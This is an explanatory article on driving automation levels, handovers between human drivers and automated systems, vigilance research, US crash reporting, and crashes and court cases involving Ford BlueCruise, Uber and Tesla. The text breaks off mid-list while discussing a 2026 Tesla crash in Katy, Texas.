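# Handover and mixed-traffic safety when human and automated drivers share the road

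## Levels of automation and who must watch the road

Driving automation is hardware and software that continuously does part or all of the driving, rather than intervening only briefly in an emergency. Some systems hold the lane and the speed while a person supervises, and others drive an empty taxi across a city. Both kinds share the road with human-driven cars, and two safety problems follow. A person who has to supervise the system or take over from it may be looking elsewhere or may misunderstand what it is doing. A vehicle that drives itself may also do something the people around it do not expect. A handover is any transfer of control between system and human, in either direction. Mixed traffic is traffic in which automated vehicles meet human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

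### Dividing up the driving task

Driving consists of steering, controlling speed, watching for hazards, and responding when something fails. The usual scheme for dividing these jobs between human and machine has six levels. It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, a standard published by SAE International, a professional body of engineers.

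| Level | Steering and speed | Watching for hazards | Responding when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Human | Human | Human | – |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | Some conditions |
| 2, partial automation | System | Human | Human | Some conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human, on request | Some conditions |
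| 4, driverless operation | System | System | System | Some conditions |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Everywhere |

The important change between Levels 2 and 3 is that the system takes over watching the road from the human. Only a vehicle driven by a system at Level 3 or higher counts as an automated vehicle. A car with partial automation can look much the same from the driver's seat, with the wheel turning while nobody holds it, but the person in that seat is still the driver and must watch the road.

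An SAE level describes whichever feature is running at the time, so one car can pass through Levels 0, 1 and 2 on a single trip. The levels also describe the role that the design assigns to a person, regardless of what that person does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scheme because it acts only momentarily and does not change the driver's role.

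### A stopped car on the motorway

At night on 24 February 2024, a Honda was standing still in a lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, came up behind it at about 75 mph (120 km/h). The vehicle in front of the Mustang swerved around the Honda at the last moment, but the Mustang hit it, and the Honda's driver died. The Mustang's records showed no braking or steering before the impact, from the driver or from the system. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, on this crash and a similar one in Philadelphia eight days later.

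At Level 2 the human has to act. BlueCruise brakes for some obstacles, but Ford designed the car's cruise control not to slow for a stationary vehicle when travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Ford set this limit to avoid false alarms, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason affects surrounding traffic. Emergency braking is a separate system without that limit, but Ford told NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to reach the confidence needed to react in conditions like these. A driver who assumed that the car would stop for anything in its lane was therefore mistaken. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but it did not specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

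SAE International counts avoiding collisions as part of what a Level 3 system does, so the system must detect a stopped car ahead and brake while the human looks at something else. When the system issues a takeover request, it signals the human to resume control, and this resumption is called a takeover. SAE's summary of the original 2014 levels, *Automated Driving*, used the term "request to intervene" and said that the driver should respond "promptly". The system might issue a request because of a sensor fault, or because the automated car has halted safely behind the stopped car and has no way around it. A request issued when the stopped car is already close comes too late, since a person who has been looking away needs seconds to take over.

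At Level 4, nobody inside has to do anything. The system must brake or steer around the stopped car, and if it cannot carry on, it must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stopped or otherwise stable state such as a halt on the shoulder. The boundary with Level 3 is less sharp than the table suggests, because the 2021 edition of the standard also allows some automated fallback at Level 3, according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*. Unlike a Level 3 design, however, a Level 4 design cannot rely on a person being ready to take over. Where the vehicle stops also matters to other road users, because a vehicle stopped in a live lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

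### Where a system works, and who can be caught out

All of this holds only within the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. For hands-free BlueCruise, the domain includes what Ford calls Blue Zones, which are highways with entrance and exit ramps, mapped in detail, whose lanes and curves meet set dimensions. Above 80 mph (129 km/h), the car switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel. Roadworks alone do not switch the hands-free mode off. The Philadelphia crash happened in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, where the Ford was travelling at about 72 mph.

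Responsibilities at the edge of the domain differ by level. At Level 2, the driver should already be watching when the car reaches the edge. A Level 3 system has to recognise the approaching edge and ask the driver to take over in time, while a Level 4 system has to stay inside the domain or stop.

Three groups of people can be caught out, each in a different way. The supervising driver at Level 2 must watch continuously with very little to do, and may lose attention or trust the car too much. The Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, and when asked to take over must quickly work out what is happening. People in other vehicles never agreed to share the road with automated cars and have no instructions for dealing with them. They predict what a car will do from long experience of human drivers. They can also suffer most from someone else's lapse. In the two Ford crashes, all three people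 who died were drivers of the stationary cars, while both Ford drivers had minor injuries.

### What is on the road in late 2026

Partial automation is now common. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars have it, up from 16.2% in 2020, according to ministry figures in Gasgoo's *Smart Driving Installation Rate Exceeds 70%, Trust Test Has Just Begun* (2026). Huawei reports that drivers with one recent version of its system used assisted driving for 60.8% of the distance they covered, although Gasgoo cautions that one supplier's users do not represent the whole market. In the United States, the systems are on "millions of vehicles", according to the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

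Privately owned Teslas also belong in this group. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that the company now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only by adding those cars to its own taxi fleet. Until then, their owners have to supervise the driving.

Carmakers have been retreating from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in the S-Class and EQS in 2022 and BMW in the 7 Series in March 2024, both mainly for German motorways. BMW's version cost €6,000 and worked at up to 60 km/h; Mercedes later raised its limit to 95 km/h. BMW left the option out of the revised 7 Series in spring 2026, after Mercedes had backed away from it with the revised S-Class, as heise online reported in *Autonomous Driving*. S&P Global (2026) expected the revised EQS to lose it too, and noted that Stellantis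 shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025. Private buyers in Germany will probably not find a new Level 3 car at the end of 2026, though cars sold with the option earlier are presumably still in use.

The reasons were mostly commercial. The sensors were expensive, the operational design domain was so narrow that the system kept switching itself off, and few customers wanted to pay for it. Liability was also a factor. S&P Global explains that the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas the driver remains responsible at Level 2.

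Hands-free driving is a poor guide to the level of automation, as Mercedes's replacement for its Level 3 system shows. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) describes a motorway system, due in Germany at the end of 2026, that works hands-free at up to 130 km/h, well above the old Level 3 limit. The new system does more than the old one, but the driver must again watch the road and be ready to take over at all times.

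China is the main exception to the retreat, though a smaller one than some headlines implied. In December 2025 the industry ministry cleared two models, the Deepal SL03 in Chongqing and the Arcfox Alpha S in Beijing, to use Level 3 in congested traffic on highways and urban expressways, without changing lanes. Wu (2025), in *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*, called this a shift from test licensing to real-world use, but four months later TechInsights (2026) described tightly regulated trials, not commercial launches. The small initial scale supports the more cautious description. The first batch of Level 3 number plates went to three cars, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates*.

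The final text of China's first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 became public around the start of September 2026 (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026). On 2 December BYD announced a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, and one of its executives has said commercial deployment could come in 2028 (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026).

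Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Of these, 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Tesla began commercial service much later, on 3 September 2026, with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so an occupant cannot take over as a fallback. On the day service began, the regulator opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla has since put the car on sale to the public for $29,990, with deliveries possible from December (Klender, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, 2026).

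### What the US crash reports count

Much of what is known about crashes involving these systems in the United States starts with the federal Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes to the regulator, NHTSA. The current rules are in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025.

A crash falls under the order if the system was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The window matters for handovers because it includes crashes in which the system quit, or the driver grabbed the wheel, shortly before impact. It also includes crashes in which the driver tried to switch the system on but the car rejected the attempt.

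Which crashes companies must report depends on the level of automation. At every level, they must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Level 3 and above, they must also report any crash after which a vehicle needs towing, and file monthly reports of lesser crashes, generally those with more than $1,000 of property damage. The data therefore exclude Level 2 crashes that do no more than dent a bumper.

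This makes the totals a poor basis for comparison. The biggest gap is that the order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. If one company has 100 crashes over 200 million miles and another has 10 over 2 million, the first has ten times as many crashes but a lower rate, at 0.5 per million miles compared with 5.

The counts also depend on what a company can find out. A robotaxi operator has sensors all over the vehicle and learns of a scrape almost at once. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and the maker may never learn of a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner gets in touch. A company with good data links can therefore look worse than a rival that learns of fewer of its crashes. NTSB found this weakness in the Ford cases, where the cars did not send the company data on airbag deployment, and it judged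 the federal data on Level 2 crashes "likely not comprehensive". The counts can also be too high, because a single crash may generate several reports and companies must report allegations they have not verified.

The counts also differ from ordinary crash statistics in which crashes they include. Figures for human drivers usually come from police reports, and Waymo cites a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The reports on automated vehicles include very light contacts. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing crash rates fairly requires mileage from another source and the same definition of a crash for human and automated drivers.

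## Why people stop paying attention when a car drives itself

Crash reports can show that a driver failed to brake, but they rarely show why. People often confuse four common explanations. A vigilance decrement is a decline in the ability to notice rare events the longer someone keeps watch, and it affects even people who are trying hard. Complacency means checking less often than the risk calls for because the automation has worked well so far. Overreliance means depending on a system for more than it can do, and so failing to supervise it. NTSB concluded that drivers' overreliance contributed to the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Deliberate misuse means knowingly breaking the rules, such as by hanging a weight on the steering wheel so that the car detects a hand.

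The same driver can show all four in a single month, but the remedies differ. A clearer manual might correct a false belief about what the car can do, but it will not help someone whose attention has faded. It is also unlikely to stop someone from hanging a weight on the wheel, since that person probably understood the manual already.

### From radar screens to control rooms

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and highly motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In Mackworth's clock test, a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double step, which the subject had to report. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of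 the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in attention. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, notes that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This is discouraging for car makers, whose manuals rely on such urging.

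Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Many use signal detection theory, in which an observer receives a noisy impression and reports a signal when the impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from a signal and the average impression from background, measured in standard deviations. If d′ falls, signals become harder to tell from background. If the threshold rises instead, the observer sees as well as before but is more reluctant to report anything, so correct detections and false alarms both fall. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a rising threshold, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found falling sensitivity. Jerison and Pickett suggested the same year that observers stop looking some of the time. This is the easiest possibility to check in drivers, because a camera can record where they look.

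The decline is not universal, either. Adams and colleagues gave people complex displays with 6 to 36 possible signal sources and found little or no decline in detection over several hours, though their subjects still missed signals. A busy road is arguably closer to those displays than to a clock face. A laboratory finding that applies more directly to cars is that people detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent. Practice with frequent signals also helps them detect rare ones later. The driver of a car that rarely makes mistakes gets neither the frequent signals nor the practice.

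*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) extended the problem to automated factories, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. They install the automation because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is doing the job properly. The operator's manual skill also fades from lack of use. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly has had no such time.

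Bainbridge also doubted that people could be forced to pay attention. Some plants made operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing them. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and argued that a plant should not be built if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

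### How often drivers have to step in

The argument against having people supervise automated cars is that better automation can make supervision worse. Good automation seldom needs help, and people cannot stay alert for events that seldom happen. When the car does need help, it needs it urgently. Making failures rarer therefore also leaves the driver less prepared for those that remain.

Today's partial automation needs a lot of help from drivers. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 real takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models over 2,585 drives, an average of more than six per drive. Many were planned, such as those before a turn, a lane change or a red light. After removing these and unclear cases, the researchers had 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was only keeping to the lane or following another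 car.

These figures are not typical of all drivers. The recordings came from cars fitted with openpilot, an open-source driving system that either drove the car or logged data while the factory system drove, and enthusiasts contributed many of them. Still, these systems seem to need help fairly often in ordinary driving, though dangerous failures are probably rare. A driver who takes over before every exit gets plenty of practice when the need is obvious in advance, but very little at spotting a stationary car ahead while travelling at 75 mph.

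### What drivers do while the car steers

People in the laboratory studies were trying to pay attention, but on the road many drivers find something else to do. Much of the on-road evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, working with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

In an early study, ten drivers used a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for a month. By the end, they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures are from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) and were corrected after the researchers found errors and recoded the video. Because the study had only ten drivers, it is better evidence that disengagement increased than of how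 much it increased.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two further month-long studies. In one, 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo S90 in three groups, with the car's software updated between groups. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or handled electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, made up only of frequent highway drivers, did not, but its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system.

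The other study followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot for a total of just over 12,000 miles. The car issued 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how quickly they had to nudge the wheel. They also looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did things other than driving more often in the seconds around each reminder. This looks more like learned misuse than fading attention, and it resembles Bainbridge's operators filling in their logs.

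*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) is the main evidence on the other side. The researchers gave each of 30 commuters one of five Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks and told them not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. The days without automation provide a needed comparison because drivers choose when to switch a system on. They used it less in heavy traffic and roadworks, so automated driving tends to happen in easy conditions, when a person might pick up a phone anyway.

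Drivers showed more fatigue and did more secondary tasks during automated driving than during stretches when they had chosen to drive manually. But neither differed significantly between automated driving and days when automation was off limits, although drivers used the radio more with automation on. Texting was rare in the first week and became much more common later, regardless of whether automation was on. Some of that rise may have come from people getting used to the cameras.

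This weakens the IIHS results but doesn't overturn them. Drivers may have grown more careless over a month partly because they got used to the car or to being filmed, and that objection applies most strongly to the ten-driver study. But Cooper and colleagues had few participants, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Their volunteers also had clean driving records and an hour of supervised practice on the road, which most buyers never get. Even in this group, attention warnings became more frequent over the weeks.

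Data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars also point to a modest effect. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) compared real in-car glances with a computer model's predictions. The model slightly overestimated how long drivers looked away with lane centring on and underestimated it with lane centring off, so it exaggerated the difference.

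Drivers who answered the survey in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* said that they monitored their car's performance most of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the video from the Volvos, which is better evidence than drivers' own accounts.

The studies suggest that many drivers don't keep watching for half an hour on a real road, and that some get worse with practice. But nobody has shown that drivers are incapable of it, so the evidence supports a weaker claim than the argument makes.

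### How urgent the help is

In takeover experiments, researchers usually signal the driver to act and time the response. Real takeovers at Level 2 often happen without a signal. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering, drivers had begun to do so before the system disengaged. Most of these drivers had evidently noticed something and acted on their own judgement.

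The researchers measured danger by time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has 3 seconds. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time-to-collision in the following five seconds was lower than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. This is partly expected, because a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect, but it means the risk continues briefly after the human takes control.

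Wang and Zhou then fitted a model of how people brake. It depends mainly on looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining distance, or the inverse of time-to-collision. They applied the model to the moments before takeover and found that drivers were more likely to disengage the automation when the car approached with more looming than a human driver would have allowed, that is, when it braked later than they would have.

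*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge's tradition, argues that engineers treat human variability as a liability when it is indispensable. Thousands of early interventions fit that view and count in favour of human supervision. But the dataset cannot show the cases in which a driver noticed nothing and never took over, and those are the ones that kill people. Although most help is not urgent, some may be needed within a few seconds.

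### Fewer failures and worse supervision

Even if drivers supervise a better system less well, they may still be safer overall because the system needs them less often. The number of crashes depends on how often the car needs the driver to step in, multiplied by how often the driver then fails to do so.

Suppose a car gets into trouble 10 times in a million miles and the driver misses one case in ten, resulting in one crash. If an improved system gets into trouble only 4 times but its bored driver misses half of them, there are two crashes. Once the car gets into trouble less than once in a million miles, it is safer than the original even if the driver is asleep. Better automation can therefore be more dangerous until it is reliable enough to make up for the driver's inattention. Crash data are needed to tell whether a given car has reached that point.

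The most careful test so far is *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024). Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, used police-reported crashes from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022 to test whether partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that simpler safety features already prevent. For crashes into the vehicle ahead, Cicchino compared cars with partial automation to cars with automatic emergency braking alone. For lane-departure crashes, the comparison was with cars that had lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when a car drifts. A rate ratio of 0.74 means that cars with partial automation had 26% fewer crashes per mile. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

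| Car and crash type | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW models, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Cars with the Nissan system did better on motorways, but the benefit was at least as large on slow local roads, where drivers would rarely have the system on, so something else probably explains it. The cars may have had better headlights, since the difference in lane departures was larger in the dark. People who pay extra for the system may also drive differently. The president of IIHS was blunter than the paper, calling partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

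The study gives no good evidence of harm either, although it could easily have missed some. Cicchino knew which cars had the system but not when drivers were using it. In an earlier trial, drivers used Volvo's system for 8% to 20% of their motorway miles. If a system doubled the crash risk while running but ran for a tenth of the miles, the overall rate would rise by 10%, which is well inside the BMW interval. The cars were also early designs from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better or make drivers less attentive.

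Any benefit would be limited, because only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstate highways, and emergency braking already prevents some of those. Leslie and colleagues found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without the Super Cruise system. Goodall found that Tesla's published figures overstated Autopilot's advantage because they did not adjust for its heavy use on freeways.

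Simpler crash-avoidance features have a much stronger safety record than partial automation. In IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), the fullest package of these features on Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 was associated with 39% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding a feature to detect tired or distracted drivers brought no further improvement. The study did not test partial automation, but it shows that a clear safety benefit can be seen in insurance data.

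### Google gives up on the takeover

Google decided early that the supervision problem was not worth solving. In autumn 2012, it lent cars with a motorway self-driving system to employees outside the project, who promised to watch the road the whole time and knew that cameras were filming them. In its monthly report for October 2015, the project described one employee who turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone with while the car was doing 65 mph. John Krafcik, who ran the project's successor, Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that the footage also showed people napping and putting on make-up.

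Google dropped the motorway product and set out to build cars that would never need the person inside to take over. The only evidence was the company's own account. Google published no rates and had a commercial interest in the idea that only full automation was good enough. Still, the IIHS volunteers later behaved in much the same way, though less dramatically.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Companies testing driverless cars still needed people to supervise the prototypes. One of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the vehicle and was paid to watch the road.

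The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 45 mph. The lidar listed in the table is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
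| 5.2 | Lidar detects her, and the class changes to "other", not moving |
| 4.2 | The class changes back to vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The class switches several times between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | The class changes to bicycle |
| 1.5 | The class returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | The class is bicycle again, fully in the lane, and steering round is no longer possible |
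| 0.2 | The car begins to slow and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The sensors picked Herzberg up more than 100 metres away. The software never classed her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. When it finally registered an emergency, a built-in delay held back braking for one second. Uber had added the delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms and was relying on the operator to act in the meantime, but the system gave the operator no warning until the delay was over.

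Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console for most of those seconds and looked up about one second before impact. According to NTSB, Vasquez looked away from the road for about a third of the whole trip, and a phone was streaming a television talent show. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. It named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because of the phone.

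The NTSB also criticised Uber. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months before the crash. Cameras recorded what operators were doing, but managers rarely looked at the footage. Uber had no adequate way of dealing with complacency among operators watching a car that mostly drove well, and the NTSB attributed this to a poor safety culture. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

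### Who takes the blame

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The next year a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for behaviour over which they had little control. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

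The Tempe crash fits the idea only in part. Uber chose the one-second delay, the single operator and the lax oversight, and no one was punished for those choices in the criminal case. But Vasquez had a brake pedal and several seconds to use it. Looking at a phone is also different from losing focus after a long, uneventful watch, which willpower can't reliably prevent. The defence disputed this account, saying that the show was playing only as audio and that Vasquez was glancing at a work device. If that was true, more of the fault lay with how Uber had set up the job.

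In August 2025, a Florida jury divided the blame for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

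Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

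This runs against Elish's pattern, because a manufacturer paid for part of a driver's inattention, though the driver still carried two-thirds of the fault. The reasoning has some support in the industry. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the more than 1,000 transport specialists surveyed said advertising overstates what driver-assistance systems can do. A brake manufacturer paid for the survey, which measures opinion rather than harm.

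Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 a coalition of business groups asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would cap punitive damages at about $128 million, based on the amounts awarded against Tesla.

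## When the driver does not know what the system is doing

At the Key Largo trial, Tesla argued that George McGee's foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's speed control. McGee was also bending down to look for a phone, so inattention alone could explain the crash. But a driver who was watching the road with a foot on the accelerator could also have expected the car to stop at the junction. That driver would have seen the parked SUV and waited for the car to brake. Telling people to keep their eyes on the road does not correct a false belief about whether the car will brake for them.

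### Mode error and automation surprise

The psychologist Donald Norman used the term mode error for an action that suits one mode of a device when the device is in another, like typing a password with caps lock on. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots, extended the idea in the 1990s, most famously in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). A simple device changes mode only when someone changes it, but an airliner's automation can also change mode by itself, for instance when the plane reaches a set altitude. A pilot who misses the change can then fail to do something the new mode requires. In a car, a mode error is an action, or a failure to act, caused by a false belief about which state the system is in.

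An automation surprise happens when a system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user expected. People often discover a mode error this way. Sarter and Woods attribute these surprises to a combination of automation that acts on its own, poor feedback from it, and gaps in users' understanding, more than to carelessness.

The crash of Air Inter flight 148 near Strasbourg in January 1992 is a standard example. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had dialled in 33, for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode where 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft came down more than three times as fast as it should have and hit a mountain, killing 87 people.

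Drivers can fail to respond even when they are paying attention, as Trent Victor and colleagues showed in 2018 in test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After half an hour of very reliable automated driving, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, much as happened in San Antonio. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it, and an eye-tracking camera would have rated all 21 as attentive. People on a test track may assume they will be kept safe, so the figure could be too high for real roads.

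Those drivers knew the system was on but were wrong about what it would do, which is not strictly a mode error. Both errors leave a driver waiting for the car to act, but correcting them takes different information.

### The system is off, or only partly on

Partial automation combines speed control with lane centring, and in many cars the two can switch off separately. If the lane markings fade, lane centring may switch off while the car continues to control its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. On a straight road this feels almost the same as before, and the only visible sign may be a small symbol changing colour. The driver may not realise that lane centring is off until the next bend.

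In a 2019 study, IIHS tested whether people could read these symbols. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz E-Class with a Level 2 system, and half of them were briefed on the display first. Most people understood basic items such as the set speed. But most of those without the briefing struggled to work out why lane centring was sometimes inactive, as did some of those with it. The volunteers had nothing to do but watch, so real drivers would probably do worse, although owners have months to learn the display.

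Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is around them and what will happen next), recorded her experience driving a Tesla Model S for six months. She reported in 2017 that she experienced mode confusion despite her expertise. Her account covers one driver and an early version of the software.

No one knows how often such errors lead to crashes. The federal crash reports include failed attempts to switch the system on, which helps identify some crashes that these errors may have caused. However, a data recorder stores the state of the system but not what the driver believed about it.

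### An override with the accelerator

Pressing the brake normally switches partial automation off, but pressing the accelerator usually doesn't. The car goes faster while the driver presses the pedal, and the system may stay engaged and resume control of the speed afterwards. This is useful when a car is slow to proceed at a junction, but it means the car is neither fully automated nor fully manual.

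On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the front of a brick house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that self-driving was on. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, but had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

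KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy area home* (2026) sets out the more detailed sequence in the police affidavit. The car slowed almost to a stop, and the driver pressed the accelerator, overriding the speed the system had chosen. FSD switched on the indicator as the car approached a left turn. The steering wheel began to turn left, then turned right as the driver pressed the pedal, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*. Within six seconds the pedal was fully down. The car reached 73 mph, hit a kerb and left the ground. Investigators found no braking in the last minute and no stuck pedal, trapped floor mat or other mechanical fault.

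These data are good evidence of what the driver's foot did, but they leave at least four explanations open:

- The driver may have taken over deliberately and lost control. Investigators found searches from May on the driver's phone for phrases such as "tesla fsd too timid", which suggest a motive for pressing the accelerator but not for driving at a house.
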